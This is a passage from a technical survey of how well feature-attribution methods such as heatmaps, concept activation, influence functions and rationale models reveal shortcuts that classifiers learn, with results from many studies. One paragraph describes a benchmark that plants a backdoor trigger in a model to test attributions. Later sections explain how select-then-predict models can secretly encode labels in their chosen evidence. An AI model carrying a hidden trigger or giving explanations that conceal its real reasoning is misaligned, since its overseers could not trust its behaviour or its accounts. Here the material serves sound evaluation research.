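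Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. A heatmap that marks the dog could therefore be correct. Either the animal or the background may be enough, as with the classifier that reports disease if there is a tag or a lesion. They also point out that a background with the animal cut out still contains the animal's outline, so a heatmap that marks everything around a dog could mean that the network recognises the dog's shape.

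The scores also depended heavily on the standard. Adebayo and colleagues measured how visually similar each heatmap was to the ideal one, and VarGrad scored 0.075. When they weighted the ideal heatmap by the same method's heatmap of the background without an animal, VarGrad scored 0.98. The second standard partly measures how similar a method's heatmaps are to each other, so a high score is weak evidence that the method is faithful.

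Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared how much a feature mattered to two networks, without claiming to know exactly how much it mattered to either. They pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, giving 100,000 images, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7% and slightly raised the second's. A good method should therefore give the object more attribution in the first network than in the second. Grad-CAM distinguished the two networks better than the other heatmap methods, while guided backpropagation produced similar heatmaps for both.

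Yang and Kim also trained scene classifiers on data in which a dog appeared in every picture of certain scenes. Zhou and colleagues object that such a network can rely entirely on the scene, because the scene still predicts the label perfectly. Yang and Kim had checked this by removing the dog. When the dog had appeared only in bamboo forests during training, removing it reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. The dog therefore mattered for some pictures, but the network still recognised most of the forests without it. The comparison between networks is reasonable as an average, but it does not provide a correct heatmap for any particular picture.

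*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attributions with a technique borrowed from attacks on AI models. Researchers train a model to change its answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in an image, then check whether the attribution falls on the trigger. The rest of the image still matches the original class, so it cannot explain the new answer.

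### Networks with hand-set weights

Even perfect accuracy may not show which part of a planted cue a network uses. In an example from *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the intended evidence was objects in the centre and at the edge of an image, but a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. The joint effective region has the same limitation, because it shows where the evidence must be but not which pixels within it the network uses.

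Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. The images contain patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network names the colour that covers the most pixels. Its basic operation is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. To detect whether a whole number x is greater than i, the network calculates

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

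The function I_{>i}(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting I_{>N}(x) from I_{>N−1}(x) gives 1 only when x equals N. To detect a colour, the network runs one such detector for each of the red, green and blue values, adds the results and subtracts 2. The total is above zero only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels.

The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, and every pixel in the coloured patches has an equal effect on the count for its colour. Pixels of the winning colour support the answer and those of the other patches count against it, so the researchers also know the correct sign of each pixel's score. They judged a method to have failed if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.5:

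- **SHAP:** a version for neural networks found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.
- **LIME:** the result depended on how another program divided the image into patches. LIME failed with one such program and passed with two others.
- **Integrated gradients:** the method passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black.
- **Grad-CAM:** it passed as a way of finding pixels that support the answer, after the researchers blurred the correct heatmap to allow for its coarseness.

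The result for integrated gradients is worrying because black is a common default baseline. People can barely tell the black baseline from the correct one. With the correct baseline, background pixels score zero because they match it, but with black they can receive credit for evidence that the network does not use. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows which baseline is correct.

Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check erasure tests. They ranked the attribution methods by insertion score and compared that ranking with the one based on the correct heatmaps. The correlation was 0.42, where 1 means identical rankings. They then added connections that made the network behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, and the correlation fell to 0.02. For deletion scores, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This supports the objection that unfamiliar inputs distort such tests, although real networks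 may respond to those inputs differently from a network designed to behave erratically.

Testing a method on a network with hand-set weights gives the most certain result of all these tests, but such a network is also the least like the models people want to explain. A method that fails the test cannot be faithful for every network of this general type, though passing shows much less.

### Tests on newer models

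Later tests have used larger language models and subtler cues. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The models had to work out a rule from examples in the prompt. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. A single further example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. An explanation of a correct answer should give this deciding example a high score.

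The gradient norm was again the best of the gradient methods in most tasks, and integrated gradients were the worst of them in all six. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. The strongest language models are now far more capable than any in this study, so the gradient norm's success with BERT is not a good reason to trust it on those models.

Removing each example in turn worked best overall, but it often missed the deciding one. In a task where the answer was either the letter in a certain position or the odd one out, this method ranked the deciding example first only 56.0% of the time for the smallest Gemma-2 model. Ye and colleagues found that this model used the position rule by default. Without the deciding example, it was right 98.0% of the time when the position rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when the odd-one-out rule was correct. If the deciding example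 confirms the default, removing it doesn't change the answer. Replacing it with an example of the other rule would, so, as with the missing watermark, whether the example counts as important depends on what replaces it, if anything.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticise earlier tests for planting only extreme shortcuts. Their own shortcuts were actors' names, which are ordinary words in film reviews and could plausibly become shortcuts by accident. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

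The model learned to rely on the actors' names from very few examples. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%. When the names appeared in 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. At a lower frequency, accuracy still fell by 4% when only 80% of an actor's reviews had the matching label.

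To test explanations, Eshuijs and colleagues put either the "negative" actor or a random actor into the same 1,000 positive reviews and compared the scores of the two names. LIME distinguished them better than integrated gradients did. The researchers' own method, head-based token attribution, did as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It works in three steps:

1. Find the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, whose output pushes most strongly towards one label.
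2. For each word, multiply the attention it receives from a head by how strongly the information taken from that word favours one label over the other.
3. Add up the results over the selected heads.

The method needs one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. Switching off the selected heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 to 6 percentage points, which confirms that they carried much of the shortcut. But the researchers designed the method after studying how this model processes these names, so the comparison favours it. They warn that the method may highlight the final full stop of a sentence if the model has gathered the meaning of the whole sentence there.

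For images, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which a white square in the corner indicates a car. On images with the square, the highest point of the heatmap was in that corner 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the highest point was still there 56% and 92% of the time. A network trained without the marker rarely produced such heatmaps, so the effect came from what the other network had learned. That network probably treated the missing square as evidence that the picture did not show a car, so a heatmap that highlights the empty corner may be correct even though it looks like an error.

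*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much images and text each contribute to the decisions of classifiers that use both. A marker planted in the images raised the image's average contribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. A line of text beginning "Site:", similar to a hospital label, raised the text's contribution from 41.2% to 72.9%. The method flags decisions that rely unusually heavily on either the image or the text. It detected every case of the image shortcut and 73.8% of the text cases, with no false alarms. A looser threshold detected 81.0% of the text cases but also flagged 4.4% of normal inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. These rates are rough because the test groups had at most 15 inputs each. The researchers checked that the classifier had followed the shortcut in each case they counted.

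### From planted cues to natural ones

Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method that does well on artificial images may not do well on real ones. They argue that the test is still useful because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This is reasonable for a given type of model, but the gradient norm did poorly on the LSTM and was the best method on BERT. A failure on one network is therefore not enough to reject a method for all networks.

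A method that succeeds on one shortcut is even less reliably successful on another. On the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 when the shortcut was a single token in long film reviews, but 0.35 when it was a token in context in the same reviews. Both shortcuts are much simpler than most natural ones.

Natural cues can also be rare, or appear in a different place in each image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by combining heatmaps with maps of the objects in each image, then summarising the results across many images. The method detected planted shortcuts even when they affected only a small fraction of the images.

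Other cues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that networks can use such cues to identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. A heatmap might mark the right pixels without helping anyone recognise the cue. The paper instead compares which regions matter to three networks: the one under examination, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. This requires the developer to suspect that sex is a shortcut and to have labels for it.

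A model may also rely only slightly on a natural cue, so two recent tests vary the strength of the planted cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a shortcut to between 0% and 100% of the images and measures reliance by how much accuracy falls when the shortcut is missing. As this fall grows, a good explanation method should attribute less to the real content of the images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) explains a prediction by marking the pixels of training images that influenced it. As a planted patch became more common in the training data, networks misclassified more ships with the patch as dogs, and a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. Such tests are closer to practice than tests where the cue alone determines the prediction, because a developer needs to know how much a model relies on a shortcut as well as whether it does.

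Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model. Developers would train a similar model that must use a known cue, then check that the method finds it. The differences between BERT and the LSTM are a strong reason to use the same type of network and the same settings as the real model. But developers still have to guess what kind of cue to plant, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations have been much better at confirming suspected cues than at revealing unexpected ones.

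## A hospital tag the user has not been told about

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a hospital should use a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and she doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image. Her problem is harder than those in the earlier studies. The tests with birds and reviews measured whether an explanation marks a cue that the researchers had planted, and the students in the wolf and husky study had two revealing mistakes to help them. Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim studied the engineer's problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

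They used X-rays of children's hands, which the network sorts into five stages of development, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added one of three cues to a single class, such as the pre-puberty stage for hands:

- **Tag:** the letters "MGH", like a hospital's label.
- **Stripe:** a distinctive pair of vertical stripes.
- **Blur:** a blurred background, which people are unlikely to notice.

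### The spurious score

To establish whether a network had learned the cue, the researchers took images without it that the network did not assign to the cue's class, then added the cue. The spurious score is the share of these images that switch to that class. If f is the network and j is the cue's class, then

spurious score = P(f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

If adding the tag makes the network reclassify 90 out of 100 older children's hands as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly, but they exclude networks that rely partly on a cue, which may be more common in practice.

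### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

The researchers compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which gives identical images a score of 1. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used it for three measures:

- **Known cue:** how similar is the spurious network's heatmap of an image with the cue to an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue? A high score is good.
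- **Unknown cue:** how similar are the spurious and normal networks' heatmaps of an image without the cue? A high score is bad, because the heatmap would give the engineer no cause for concern.
- **False alarm:** how similar are the two networks' heatmaps of an image with the cue? A high score is bad, because only one of the networks uses the cue.

They also compared the normal network's heatmap of an image with the tag to the ideal heatmap for the spurious network. The table shows the results for hand X-rays:

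| Cue and measure | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: normal network against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
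| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but none marked the blurred background. Results for the stripe were similar to those for the tag.

The false alarms are a serious problem. Gradient heatmaps scored 0.65 for similarity to the ideal heatmap when the network used the tag and 0.56 when it did not. With dog photographs, the normal network's heatmaps scored slightly higher than the spurious network's, 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag in a gradient heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation had the best scores for the known tag, but its failure in the test with random weights suggests that it would mark a sharp-edged tag whether or not the network used it.

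Other methods can do better at finding a known cue. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted cues in chest X-rays and measured how many of the cue's pixels were among the top 10% in the heatmap. They counted only images in which the cue changed the prediction. SHAP did extremely well with a hospital tag but poorly with bright vertical lines. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier had learned the cue.

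*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similarly large difference between methods. The researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes against a coast and cats in a bedroom. It classified 90.1% of the backgrounds correctly when they were shown alone, but only 58.5% of the objects shown alone. Heatmaps from a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad-Squared had a similarity of 0.81 to the background, compared with 0.25 for integrated gradients alone.

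### What the unknown-cue scores mean

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the heatmap methods reliably reveals an unknown cue, but their own scale does not fully support this. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on that scale. The two networks' heatmaps therefore looked quite different even though the images contained no tag, and they differed even more with the blur.

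However, two normal networks with different random starting weights could also produce different heatmaps, so the difference may not come from the cue. A score of 0.37 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar normal networks' heatmaps are to each other.

Even a real difference would be of little use to the engineer, because she has only one network. She can't tell that its heatmap of an untagged knee is unusual without a normal network to compare it with, and if she had one, she could use that instead. She could train a second network on another hospital's images, but the two might differ for many harmless reasons, and the comparison wouldn't direct her to the tag.

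The unknown-cue measure is also pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that she looks only at images without the tag. If she checks images from the hospital that supplied the training data, some will probably have the tag, and a heatmap can mark it even if she doesn't suspect it. She would still need to ask for an explanation of the class that the tag indicates, then recognise the bright spot as a problem.

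*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers added coughs to recordings so that an emotion classifier would rely on them. The explanations located the coughs in those recordings with an average AUC of 0.92. The paper argues that such explanations would expose this reliance to a developer who did not know about it. This is plausible, because a cough is easy to recognise, but nobody tested whether an unsuspecting listener would conclude that the classifier relied on it. The explanations also gave the cough some importance for a classifier trained on the original recordings. The researchers think this is reasonable, because an unfamiliar sound may affect that classifier's scores too.

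### Concepts and influential training images

Heatmaps are not the only explanations that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Concept activation measures how much a class depends on an idea that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". The version they used, TCAV, works as follows:

1. Collect images that contain the concept and images that do not.
2. Record the network's internal activity for each image at a chosen layer.
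3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights give a direction, v, that represents the concept.
4. Measure how much the score for a class changes when the internal activity moves slightly in that direction. This is the product ∇h · v, where h is the class score as a function of the activity.

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors use to judge age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers also tested the tag or the stripe as a concept, the method detected the network's reliance on it. The method did not detect the blur even when they tested for it, but it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

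But the user has to think of the tag first. When the researchers tested only the medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. They also tried ACE, which finds concepts automatically by dividing images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

A third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If a prediction for a tagged hand depends mostly on other tagged hands, the user may notice what they have in common. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test image t would change if a training image i counted slightly more in training:

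influence of i on t = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. This is hard to calculate for a large network, so they applied it to a simpler model trained to imitate the network.

When the test image had the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the network was spurious. To see this, the user again has to pick a suitable test image and notice the pattern. A common quality check, which measures the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, would even make the spurious network look better. That share rose when the network relied on the cue, because only pre-puberty training images had the tag, so a network that matches images by tag also matches them by class.

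### A study with 200 participants

To find out whether people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess networks that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings:

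| Explanation | Not warned: normal network | Not warned: spurious network | Warned: normal network | Warned: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned about the cue and saw concept activation rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for people who do not know about the cue.

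The ratings can be read more favourably. Without a warning, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3, and each result was statistically significant. Influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal network, so they may simply have made people more cautious. SmoothGrad and concept activation lowered only the rating of the spurious network, as a useful explanation should.

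Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, interprets the study this way. Her review of 68 user studies of heatmaps finds that the evidence of a benefit is most consistent when people look for faults or biases in a model. But she also warns that developers who find one apparent problem in a few examples may stop looking for others, and that in one study heatmaps helped people less when a model did not rely on an artefact than when it did.

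A drop from 4 to 3 might prompt someone to investigate, but it would not stop a hospital from using the network. A lower rating also doesn't show that the participant identified the cue. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and warned participants who saw no explanation gave the spurious network a higher median than the normal one, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. Unusual evidence may also be much harder to recognise in an X-ray than in a picture of a dog, because most people know what a dog looks like.

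### A classifier that reads the explanations

An explanation might contain information about a shortcut even if people can't see it there. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its accuracy on the test is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would score 0.5.

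The idea comes from information theory. If the two kinds of explanation are equally common, the lowest average error that a classifier can achieve, measured in bits, is

lowest error = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the two groups of explanations are. If the groups are identical, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If they never overlap, D is 1 and a perfect classifier makes no errors. In practice, the classifiers were rarely good enough for their error to give a reliable estimate of D, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

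They used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes and three cues: a small square, a stripe and faint noise over the whole image. The table shows the overall scores for integrated gradients and for a method that ranks influential training images:

| Cue | Flat shapes: heatmaps | Flat shapes: influential images | 3D shapes: heatmaps | 3D shapes: influential images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 1.00 | 0.675 |
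| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.996 | 0.867 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.987 | 0.703 |

A concept-based method did worse in almost every case. With the 3D shapes, the classifier identified the kind of network from its heatmap at least 98% of the time, even for images that had no cue and did not belong to the cue's class. The researchers saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. With the flat shapes, the classifier was right 59% to 69% of the time on such images.

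Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. They built ideal heatmaps that marked the cue or its usual position for a spurious network and the shape for a normal one. The two kinds should have been easy to tell apart, but they scored 0.991 for similarity on the unknown-cue measure. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure. A fixed scale for structural similarity is therefore unreliable, so the scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for hand X-rays are weak evidence for either an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion.

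The experiment shows that heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even when the cue is absent from the image, but it does not give the engineer a way to find an unknown cue. To train the classifier, she would need dozens of networks that rely on the same cue and dozens that do not, so someone must already know the cue. The researchers trained and tested each classifier on the same cue, so the scores don't show whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on stripes.

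The classifier may also detect side effects of the altered training data. A network that can rely on a stripe may learn less about shapes, and this could change all its heatmaps. Detecting this change would still be a useful warning, but it would not reveal what the network relies on.

### Proposing cues in words

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods. Another approach is to list possible cues in words, then test each one on the model. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) applies a method called BEE to notes that accompany chest X-rays. BEE identified the phrase "chest examination" as linked to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note, which should not affect the correct answer, made the classifier miss 2.2% more of the notes that reported a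 finding. The classifier also gave the label "no finding" to a sentence that mentioned a chest examination but explicitly reported signs of disease.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate a similar process for text. Their main test uses pairs of sentences, where a classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The process has five steps:

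1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'".
2. Another language model checks the programs, and the system removes duplicates.
3. Statistical tests select the rules that are linked to a label, then check that the link also holds in a separate part of the data.
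4. The system looks at examples where the rule is true but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier relies on the rule, it should choose that label too often.
5. A language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the answer. If the classifier's probability for the linked label falls reliably, the rule passes.

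The first three steps examine only the data, and the last two test a particular classifier. For the sentence pairs, the language model proposed 625 patterns, which the system reduced to ten. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of these for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false.

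| Rule | Linked label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability after the edit | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
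| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

The researchers cite the last rule as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee a shortcut. The principle is right, but the example is doubtful. The average drop was larger than for the rule above it, which passed, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance. The results for RoBERTa are better evidence, because the edits for three rules that BERT used had almost no effect on it.

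Sentiment classification provided a check for false alarms. The statistical tests selected words such as "bad" and "worst" in film reviews, but replacing them while preserving the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 rules that the researchers could test on two datasets passed this replacement test. Without it, the system would have reported ordinary evidence of sentiment as shortcuts.

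The third task was to identify toxic comments. Six of the ten selected rules contained terms for religion, race or sexual orientation. Together they covered six of the eight identity groups annotated in the dataset, although the system had not seen those annotations. A simpler search for individual words linked to toxicity found only insults and none of the identity groups. When the researchers used the rules to rebalance the training of BERT's final layer, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, which suggests that at least some of the rules described real faults.

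Other rules are harder to call spurious. The largest effect came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Such words are often legitimate evidence of toxicity, and removing an insult without making the comment less toxic is difficult. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. When several patterns occurred together, the edits removed them at once, so the measured effect can exaggerate the importance of each one.

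It is also unclear how well the system would find a cue that nobody has described. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use in this task. The language model's training data may have included that research, so its proposals for sentence pairs may partly come from recall. The identity terms are also a well-known source of errors in toxicity classifiers.

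The system can also miss a cue because no simple program can express it. The researchers note that it cannot find shortcuts based on topic, style or other hidden properties of a text. In one set of AI responses ranked by preference, none of 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the data had no surface cues or only cues that their rules could not describe. A comparable system for the engineer's X-rays would need a way to propose visual cues, detect them in images and remove them without changing the rest of the image.

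## Models that select their own evidence

The explanations that failed the engineer came from separate procedures run on a trained network. A select-then-predict model seems to avoid this problem, because its predictor receives only the evidence the selector picked. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes this guarantee as the design's particular advantage. If such a model diagnosed arthritis from a hospital tag, the predictor would apparently have to receive the tag, so the engineer would see it in the explanation.

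However, the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole input, and training rewards any selection that leads the predictor to the right answer. The selector can therefore infer the answer and encode it in its choice of evidence, and the predictor can learn the code because the two are trained together. This flaw, called label encoding, may also have affected Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets.

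### A full stop that means "positive"

Liu and colleagues give an example from a model of the kind Lei and colleagues introduced. A reviewer described a beer as "murky, semi-opaque honey" with a "low head", and annotators marked these words as the evidence about its appearance. The model correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance, but it selected only a full stop as its rationale.

A code like this can develop in four steps:

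1. Early in training, the selector happens to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews than from negative ones.
2. The predictor learns that a full stop indicates a positive review.
3. Picking a full stop from a positive review now produces the right answer, so training strengthens the habit.
4. Eventually a full stop means "positive", and a selection without one means "negative".

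Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and every review contains a full stop. Knowing that a review contains one says nothing about its rating, so the probability that it is positive is still 0.5. If the selector picks a full stop from 450 of the positive reviews and 50 of the negative ones, the probability that a review is positive, given that the selector picked its full stop, is 0.9. In symbols, T is the pattern, Y is the label and g is the selector:

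P(Y | T) = P(Y), but P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y)

The model created the spurious correlation between full stops and ratings, which is absent from the reviews themselves, whereas the hospital tag was already correlated with disease in the data. A developer would at least notice that a full stop is a strange reason for a rating. If the selector instead encoded its answer in ordinary words such as "nice" and "dark", the rationale could look sensible and still reveal nothing about how the selector reached that answer.

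Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. They credit Yu and colleagues with describing the problem in 2019, under the name "degeneration".

The researchers also tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a predictor on the selected words. This predictor classified about 95% of the training reviews correctly. A predictor trained on complete reviews was right only about 58% of the time when given the same words, so the researchers conclude that the words contained little real evidence.

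The 58% may be too low, because the second predictor had never been given reviews with most of the words missing. The first predictor also did badly on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training set. The experiment shows that predictors readily learn from meaningless patterns, but a selector that ignores the rating is not passing the answer to the predictor.

### An opposing selector

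To prevent such codes, Liu and colleagues add a second selector that works against the predictor:

1. The opposing selector picks words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong rating.
2. The predictor learns to treat those words as uninformative, giving each rating a probability of 0.5.
3. The original selector and the predictor also continue their normal training, and the process repeats.

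Merlin-Arthur classifiers also train against an opponent that selects misleading evidence. If the classifier treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the opponent can easily pick one from a negative review. It will struggle to find a phrase like "a beautiful ruby colour" there, so the classifier should still be able to rely on genuine evidence.

Some negative reviews do contain praise, and the opponent can exploit it. Suppose that praise appears in a share P₁ of positive reviews and a share P₂ of negative ones, and that both selectors pick it whenever they can. Liu and colleagues' analysis implies that the predictor's confidence in a positive rating, when it receives the praise, settles at

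1 − P₂ / (2(P₁ + P₂))

This is 1 if negative reviews never contain praise, and at least 0.75 if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Liu and colleagues find this reassuring, but the formula also applies to the full stop. Every review has one, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1, and the predictor would still treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review with a confidence of 0.75. The opponent makes the code less rewarding than good evidence but doesn't rule it out.

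In practice, the method worked better than this calculation suggests. An opponent could usually reverse an ordinary model's predictions, but it succeeded only about half the time against models trained with the opponent, which is what guessing would achieve.

The rationales also agreed more closely with those of human annotators. The table shows results for rationales that contained about 10% of each review. Agreement is the F1 score as a percentage.

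| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: with opponent | Agreement: ordinary | Agreement: with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 79.7 | 82.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 82.9 | 86.3 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 84.7 | 86.6 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 97.5 | 97.5 | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 97.5 | 97.0 | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 96.0 | 96.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |

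Agreement also rose for longer rationales and when the researchers added the opponent to a more advanced model. However, each text result comes from one training run, and the ordinary model's hotel scores come from an earlier paper. On two graph datasets, where the researchers averaged five runs, the gains over the ordinary model were 3.6 and 1.4 points, both within the variation between runs.

Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so the opponent's success rate is better evidence that the codes became less common. Accuracy can't replace either measure. In the hotel results, the ordinary model was right about the service 97.5% of the time, although its rationales agreed poorly with the annotators'.

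The opponent should not stop a model from using a real shortcut. If a hospital tag appears only on the X-rays of patients with a disease, the opponent cannot find one on a healthy patient's X-ray. The predictor can keep using the tag, and the selector can keep showing it. This helps a developer who wants the explanation to expose the shortcut.

### One pixel is enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a selector can encode a label in the position of a single pixel. They used L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. The selector could pick only one of an image's 784 pixels, yet the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images. The pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector can signal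 each digit by picking a different position.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every extra feature. The selector identifies the class and picks the feature that stands for it. The penalty on length is meant to make rationales readable, but it also favours selectors that encode the class in this way.

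A subtler kind of encoding omits a feature that determines which other evidence is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. A heart scan may be the best evidence if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better if it is normal. The selector can use the troponin result to choose the image, then leave the result out of the evidence it selects. Jethani and colleagues prove that training favours this omission too. A hospital tag could have the same role if a model used it to decide which part of an X-ray to examine.

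### A definition of label encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all of these cases. Let v be the set of features that an explanation selects and a their values. Let E_v be 1 when the explanation selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes the label y if, for some selections that actually occur,

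P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

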